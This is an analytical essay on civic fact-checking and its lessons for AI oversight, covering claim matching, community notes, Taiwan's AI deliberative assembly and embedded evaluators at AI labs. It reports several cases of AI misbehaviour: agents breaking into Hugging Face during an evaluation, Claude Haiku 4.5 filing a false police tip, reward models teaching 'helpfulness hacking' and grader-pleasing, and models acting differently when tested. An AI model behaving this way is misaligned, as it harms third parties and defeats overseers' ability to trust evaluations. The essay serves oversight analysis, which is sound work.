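If AI rewording defeated claim matching, every reworded copy of a rumour would need a new fact-check. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to edit claims as social media users do, then measured how well various search models found the right fact-check when a second model re-sorted the results. Plain AI rewrites lowered the score by at most about 2.5 points out of 100, and sometimes raised it.

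Other edits did more damage. When the system had to find full fact-check articles, replacing all the names in a claim lowered the scores of even the two most robust models by 10 to 12 points. Rewording the caption on the minister's clip would do little to help a forger, but changing the names of the minister and the ministry might get the clip past the software.

Performance fell most in new settings. The best search model scored about 97 on a standard set of tweets but only 64 on longer messages from another platform, on different topics and from a different period. Fact-checkers may therefore learn little from tests on familiar data about how well a tool will work in the next election.

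GPT-4o's rewrites also weren't designed to evade search. In *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025), researchers told GPT-4.1 to reword correct answers to look as unlike the question as possible. Two search models then did worse on questions they had previously got right. This task differed from claim matching, but the result suggests that deliberate evasion would work better than ordinary rewording.

Altered video is a much bigger problem. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, gave nine AI models 222 manipulated videos and had them search the web for related footage, much as Fact Link did with the fake video of Puma Shen. A model succeeded only if it identified every false point in the video. The best one, GPT-5.5, did so for 43% of all videos but only 4% of the face swaps. It was far better at explaining videos made by cutting or combining real footage.

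These figures are lower than they would be for typical fakes, because the team kept only AI-altered videos that GPT-5.5 and another model couldn't identify as fakes by looking at them. Stronger models have also come out since. But the weakness with face swaps still matters, because a forger can put a different politician's face on the same footage for each country, and each version is a new claim that needs its own rebuttal. A shared archive of original footage would help, because once one fact-checker has found the source, others can compare the next version with it.

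### Stable money

A steady income lets an organisation keep experienced people through quiet months. In the strongest example, BBC Verify, the licence fee pays for dozens of journalists who are already in place when a war or an election begins. Many of Meta's fact-checking partners had no steady income, and 38% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey cut full-time staff in 2025.

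Cofacts has lasted about ten years on donations, occasional grants and unpaid work, which makes it the main case against treating stable funding as essential. Chen points out that this makes it hard for the project to plan ahead, maintain its systems and coordinate its volunteers. It also can't pay anyone to work longer hours in a crisis.

MyGoPen, also in Taiwan, started in 2015 as a volunteer effort to help older people recognise scams. It became a company in 2019 and now has private funding and partnerships with firms such as Meta, Google and LINE. It is now more secure as an organisation, but also has more to lose if a platform ends a contract. Comparing it with Cofacts suggests that a small service can survive without stable funding but will struggle to expand quickly when it needs to.

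### AI drafts and human judgement

The growth in helpful notes on X is the best evidence for letting AI write drafts and people decide which to publish. But combining AI and people doesn't always work, and the best evidence of that is X's collaborative notes, which AI drafts and people help revise. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, only 1.8% of these notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

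The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other kind of note, and many of those posts may have had few readers. Still, the AI's ability to keep revising a note is of little use if nobody returns to rate the new version.

AI drafts could also crowd out some volunteers by making their first notes less likely to be published, though Indicator's figures suggest the number is small. If first notes succeeded as often as notes in general, about 131 of every 1,000 new authors would have had one published at the March 2024 peak, compared with 82 in May 2025. Publication makes people only about 5% more likely to write again, so with 49 fewer people published, X would lose two or three returning writers per 1,000 new authors.

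A larger effect may be on volunteers, who may stop looking for posts to answer if AI accounts keep answering them first. Indicator argues that AI note writers have partly hidden a decline in human participation. Losing raters would do the most harm, because AI accounts can't replace them. X should therefore judge its AI programme by how many people still rate notes each month, as well as by how many notes it publishes.

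Cofacts has more to lose from crowding out, since losing one regular editor could noticeably slow its replies. Its planned assistant is less risky than an independent AI account, because a volunteer remains the author and gets the credit. Leaving some easy messages for newcomers to practise on, even when the AI could answer them at once, would reduce the risk further.

### Shared open data

X makes its notes and ratings public, so others can reuse work that volunteers have already done. Arora and colleagues used the notes to build CrossNote, a prototype that labels matching posts on Bluesky and replies with the note from X. Bluesky lets outside groups run such labelling services. The team doesn't run CrossNote continuously, so it is not yet a working public service.

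Published fact-checks also help researchers build better tools. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition in matching claims within and across languages, attracted 179 participants. Its data came from a collection of 206,000 fact-checked claims and 28,000 social media posts. The new European database could support similar work if enough fact-checkers add their articles.

Meta's notes reach a large audience even though it keeps its ratings private, which suggests that a system can grow without open data. Open data makes existing answers more useful but doesn't attract people to write new ones. Cofacts publishes both its data and its code and still has few editors.

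Reuse also spreads mistakes. Contributors don't normally update a note when a court reverses a ruling or a ministry changes its policy, so a note that was accurate when written may later mislead readers. Arora and colleagues suggest rechecking time-sensitive notes against their sources before reusing them. They also warn that cross-platform matching could help someone monitor speakers or censor a point of view. A shared database therefore needs dates, a way to withdraw outdated notes and a way for people to appeal.

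### Independence and the people who pay

Fact Link's rebuttal of the fake video of Shen illustrates the value of independence, because opposition supporters could easily have dismissed the same finding from a government led by Shen's own party.

The French foreign ministry's social media account, French Response, is an example of why not every rebuttal should have to come from an independent source. A government often has the relevant facts first, and people can allow for its interests when they know the rebuttal comes from the government.

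Independence doesn't guarantee that people will believe a fact-checker. Chen writes that people online often question the Taiwan FactCheck Center's background and impartiality, and that the Center has to explain itself from time to time. Notes written by users also depend on independent organisations. Meta's Oversight Board says contributors should ideally be able to draw on independent media, so a government that silences its country's newspapers also weakens the notes people there can write.

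The hardest problem is that stable funding often conflicts with independence. Governments and platforms can afford to pay for a large staff, but fact-checkers also have to check what ministers say and what platforms spread. An organisation that refuses money from both may end up as small as Cofacts. If it accepts the money, it has to protect its verdicts from its funders, and a government can still cut its whole budget, as Congress did with American public broadcasting.

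A useful test of a fact-checker's independence is whether it could publish a damaging rebuttal of its largest funder and still pay most of its staff the following year. An organisation with three equal funders would lose a third of its income if one withdrew in response. The Meta partners that rely on the company for more than three quarters of their income would probably fail. Growing volume makes the test harder to pass, because an organisation that needs more staff may have to ask the same funder for more money.

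## Using civic fact-checking methods to oversee AI systems

A fact-checker can find the recording of the health minister's real press conference and show it to the public. Outsiders have no comparable evidence of whether an AI company trained its latest model safely, because the training data, the internal tests and much of the model's work stay inside the company. This limits what fact-checking methods can add to democratic oversight of AI, which lets the public or its representatives examine AI systems, judge them and have them changed. Citizens can still say what they want from AI, raters who disagree can help train models, and outsiders can test finished products and report faults.

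### Taiwan's online assembly

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met online for an afternoon to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect information integrity. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which commissioned the event with public money, describes it in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event with Stanford University, using deliberative polling, in which people answer the same survey before and after discussing the issues.

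The organisers used 111, the Taiwanese government's number for official messages, to text 200,000 random phone numbers. They received 1,760 valid replies, or just under 1%, and chose participants from these to match the population by gender, age and region. They also recruited some digital professionals directly. Tang, then digital minister, calls the method a "lottocracy" and compares the participants to jurors.

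The ministry's figures don't support Tang's claim that the sample also mirrored the population in education and occupation. About 88% of participants had a college degree, and about 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The ministry weighted the survey results by gender, age and region, but this could not make up for the shortage of people with less schooling.

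Participants received a handbook, reviewed by seven experts, with arguments for and against each proposal. Stanford's platform divided them into 44 groups of about ten, including 12 for digital professionals. The software handled much of the moderation by timing speakers, setting their order and prompting quiet members to speak. The groups also chose questions for a panel of eight experts.

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that a citizens' assembly did not settle whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. Some citizens wanted platforms to regulate themselves in response to public feedback, while others wanted strict government standards. They also discussed certifying AI products, publishing the criteria and letting citizens help set them.

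The survey used a scale from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-made content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| The government's AI evaluation centre should test models for information integrity | 87.9% | Not given; average score rose from 8.14 to 8.19 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
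| Platforms that harm information integrity through AI should pay large fines | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

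The two shares add up to more than 171%, so at least 71% of participants must have agreed with both statements, even though the government and the platforms can't both bear primary responsibility. Participants could support every proposal, so the survey shows little about what they would choose if they had to give something up.

The change on algorithms is more informative. Support for disclosure fell from 83% to 56% in one afternoon. The ministry doesn't explain why, but participants may have heard good arguments about trade secrets or been swayed by one persuasive expert. Either way, an ordinary opinion poll would have recorded strong support for a policy that many participants abandoned after discussing it.

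Participants also learned a little, getting about half a question more right on a short quiz. Their trust in the ministry rose by nine points to 68%. The published results compare participants only with their own earlier answers, so they can't show how much of these changes came from the discussion, the handbook, or taking part in a government event.

### From the assembly to the fraud law

In Tang's account, the assembly led directly to legislation. Three ideas passed a final vote, more than 85% of participants were happy with the package, and the rest found it acceptable. A law regulating online advertisements followed two months later. Tang adds that, according to official sources, deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025.

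The records suggest a looser connection between the assembly and the law. The cabinet approved draft anti-fraud laws in May 2024, and the legislature passed them about two months later, according to the Taipei Times (2024). So two months is about right for the time from the assembly to the draft, but the law took nearly four. None of the survey results the ministry published concerns advertising, and in its report the ministry says only that the assembly's results correspond to the draft.

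The draft matches the participants' views in part. It banned fraudulent content in online advertisements and required a clear disclosure when an advertisement used a deepfake of a person. Most participants supported the same idea for AI-made content in general, not just advertising. The assembly may have helped ministers by showing that people would accept strict rules. But the Taipei Times describes widespread public anger about fraud and broad agreement among legislators, so a similar law might well have passed without the assembly.

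The 94% figure doesn't separate the law's effect from that of other anti-fraud measures. Tang also led the ministry that held the assembly. If the law did cause much of the fall, its penalties were probably important. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* describes significant fines for platforms that don't remove verifiably fake and misleading material, such as a video of a celebrity promoting a product they never endorsed. Only the state can impose these fines, though citizens can recommend them.

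The assembly's closest link with the oversight of AI models came on 17 April 2024, when the ministry discussed the citizens' opinions with large international technology companies. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to the government's AI evaluation centre, but made no commitment.

### Public input at AI companies

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has supported similar events since 2023, and its *Alignment Assemblies* presents them as a way for everyone to help decide the direction of AI. AI companies began their own experiments in the same year. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to give the public a say over technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They favoured rules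 that had support across groups with different opinions, much as the bridging algorithm favours notes, and trained a model to follow them. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well in maths and language. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try other methods.

More recent projects have dealt more directly with the rules for products in use. For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave, then adopted some changes and rejected others. The Collective Intelligence Project has surveyed people in dozens of countries about AI through its Global Dialogues.

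These projects show that public preferences can change a model's rules at a modest cost. But the company pays, chooses the questions and decides which answers to accept. For example, people can say that a chatbot should stay neutral about elections, but they have no way to find out whether the company trained it to do so.

### Ratings as a training signal

A company could also use public judgements to train a model directly. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with ratings of community notes. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X, which has since trained a note-writing model on ratings.

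Companies already train chatbots on human feedback. Typically, a small group of people compares pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. Li and colleagues would use a whole community of raters instead:

1. People and AI models both write notes, but only people rate them.
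2. A reward model learns from these ratings to predict how different types of user would rate a new note.
3. A program combines the predicted ratings, using the bridging formula, to estimate the note's helpfulness score.
4. Training makes the AI writer more likely to produce notes with high estimated scores.
5. Human raters judge the new notes, and their ratings improve the reward model.

The third step distinguishes the method from simply rewarding popularity. Suppose four in five raters support the government, and the AI has written two notes on the clip of the health minister. One mocks opposition supporters for believing the clip. The reward model predicts a rating of 1 from government supporters and 0.1 from the opposition, for an average of 0.82. The other note links to the full recording and has a predicted rating of 0.7 from both sides. Rewarding the average would teach the AI to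 mock people. If the bridging formula's baseline prediction is 0.5 for everyone, the mocking note has a helpfulness score of about 0.05 and the plain note 0.2, before any penalties, so the AI learns to write the plain one.

Neither score depends on whether a note is true. Li and colleagues call the resulting danger "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but may be wrong. Training can amplify a small flaw in the ratings. If an AI writes 100 drafts, and the ten that exaggerate what their source says read slightly better than the rest, raters who don't open the links will prefer those ten. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted rating would then always produce a misleading note, compared with one time in ten if the draft were chosen at random.

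Something similar has happened in other kinds of training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the safety group's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over users' instructions as training goes on. That work didn't involve community notes, but it makes the danger less hypothetical.

Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI help. One model would challenge a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. This could save careful raters a lot of searching, but it would help less with those who rate in a few seconds, and the AI critic could also make mistakes. As another safeguard, professional fact-checkers could examine a random sample of notes so that part of the AI's reward would depend on accuracy, though someone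 would have to pay them.

The researchers also expect a model trained only to get high scores to settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They propose rewarding new approaches as well, though a model trained to be original might also find new ways to win raters over.

They see community ratings as a possible foundation for AI that serves people with different values. For questions about values, agreement between opposing groups is close to what one would want to measure. For example, it would be a reasonable guide to how a chatbot should discuss abortion. It is a poor guide to whether a model is safe, because raters can judge only what they see. A model that answered politely in public but ignored its instructions during a long coding task inside the company would get top ratings.

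### Testing by the public

The broadcasters' test of AI assistants showed that outsiders can find serious faults in a finished product. A patients' group could run a similar test on medical advice, or a library on local history. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project launched Weval, a website where people can write such tests and run them on many models.

People could also report faults as they come across them. Tang compares Cofacts to Spamhaus, a clearinghouse for reports of spam. A similar service for AI could collect dangerous answers from chatbots and strange messages from AI agents. Volunteers would group similar reports and try to reproduce each fault. Without such reports, a wrong answer in a private chat looks like an isolated mistake, even if thousands of people have received it.

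Such tests can cover only the publicly available version of a model. Until recently, outside experts had a similar problem because they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

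The group's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The problem arose long before there was a final version to test, and a public test of ChatGPT could not have revealed it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack had become public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic went further in carrying out this promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

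*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, gives the terms for METR at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Four organisations; Apollo sends six people |
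| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | A set subject for each organisation |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code, data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
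| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but gives it some control over evidence from staff who disagree with its account.

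The four assessments at OpenAI differ a good deal. Apollo has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares its role to contract work.

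In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Informal conversations can alert evaluators to problems that nobody thought to document. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

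Even limited access of this kind can reveal things that no public test could. In earlier work at Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Evidence that readers can't check

Fact Link could show readers the original footage behind the fake video of Puma Shen. Embedded evaluators often can't show readers the evidence behind their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although it had announced only narrow categories of redaction for the embedded team. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

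METR was about as open about this as it could be, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

The British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for METR's full report in November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White summarised the main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. White wrote that the withheld details could help other AI developers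 move faster, and accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work hard to verify.

That reason deserves some weight. If the report explained how Anthropic had doubled its pace, publishing it could speed up the race that worries the committee. But Anthropic benefits commercially from secrecy and is also deciding how much secrecy safety requires. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although their leaders had promised editorial independence. Someone familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

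Payments from an AI company may influence the evaluators who oversee it, a problem familiar to fact-checkers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture, a consulting company that will provide evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Fact-checkers paid by Meta could publish their evidence, which gave readers some protection if the payments influenced them, so evaluators whose evidence is secret need independent funding more.

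Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic announced its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. The objection about authority still stands. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask the team to leave.

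### The false police tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

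A public reporting channel would probably not have caught this. The police had the tip, but a false tip from an AI looks much like one from a prankster, so they had little reason to report it as an AI incident. If they had published it, a fact-checker might have shown that it was false, but not that Claude had written it, because the evidence for that was in Anthropic's records. Unlike Apple's false BBC headline, which appeared on many people's phones, the tip also went to a single recipient and had no visible connection to Anthropic.

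Some changes could make such cases easier to find. AI agents could identify themselves when they fill in a form. Website owners could send suspicious messages to AI companies, which would search their records for them, much as Cofacts' chatbot searches for known rumours. Rules could require companies to notify anyone affected within a few days of discovering an incident, though a deadline wouldn't make them discover it sooner. A civic group could run the address where people send their questions, but it couldn't make a company search its records or answer truthfully.

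### Powers that volunteers don't have

Civic groups can find wrong answers, collect complaints and organise discussions about what people want from AI, but they can't demand training records, order a company to stop using a model or fine it for hiding an incident. Only governments, legislatures and courts can do these things, and only where the law gives them the power. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Experts told Reuters that, without standards and legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

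Publicity gives civic groups some indirect power. A company may fix an embarrassing fault before any regulator asks it to, as Apple did. Public evidence can also help a legislature decide what to regulate. But this pressure works only if people know about the problem, and only the developer may be able to see an AI system's most worrying faults.

### Citizens and expert regulators

One reason to involve more of the public is that experts can't settle every question. A specialist may be able to estimate how likely a model is to cause a serious accident, but has no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software. Nor do specialists have special authority to decide whether publishing METR's evidence is worth revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. People outside the industry also notice different things. Broadcasters in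 18 countries, for example, found faults in languages that an American evaluator might never have tested. AI safety is also a small field in which evaluators and developers often know each other, which is a good reason to include people with no ties to either group.

Expert regulators are better placed than citizens' assemblies to do most of the checking. Finding a weakness in an AI company's monitoring takes specialised skills and weeks of work, while Taiwan's assembly lasted an afternoon. A small team can also handle confidential information that an assembly of 447 people would struggle to keep secret. Models change every few months, so oversight has to continue after an assembly ends. A regulator with legal powers can require a company to answer its questions, and the company can challenge the regulator's decisions in court.

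Regulators have weaknesses of their own. They may depend on the industry for staff and information, and a government may have reasons to protect a successful national company. Participants in Taiwan's assembly asked how the government could stay neutral when evaluating AI and whether its technical skills could keep up. They also asked how it would enforce penalties against foreign companies, a serious problem for any country without a leading AI developer.

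Most of these arguments concern different tasks, so a country doesn't have to choose one side. A citizens' assembly could help decide which risks matter most, what companies must disclose and when a regulator should stop a model's release. Its members should be required to consider the costs, because they would give the regulator little guidance if they could support every proposal. Inspectors with a legal right of access could then check whether companies comply. Civic groups could test the public products and challenge the regulator when its reports don't match what people are seeing.

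Elected representatives could examine evidence too sensitive to publish. Byrne (2026), the chair of the Commons committee, made this argument in a letter on the day of Anthropic's refusal. Byrne saw a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but none for withholding them from Parliament, and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will still need expert help to understand it, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.
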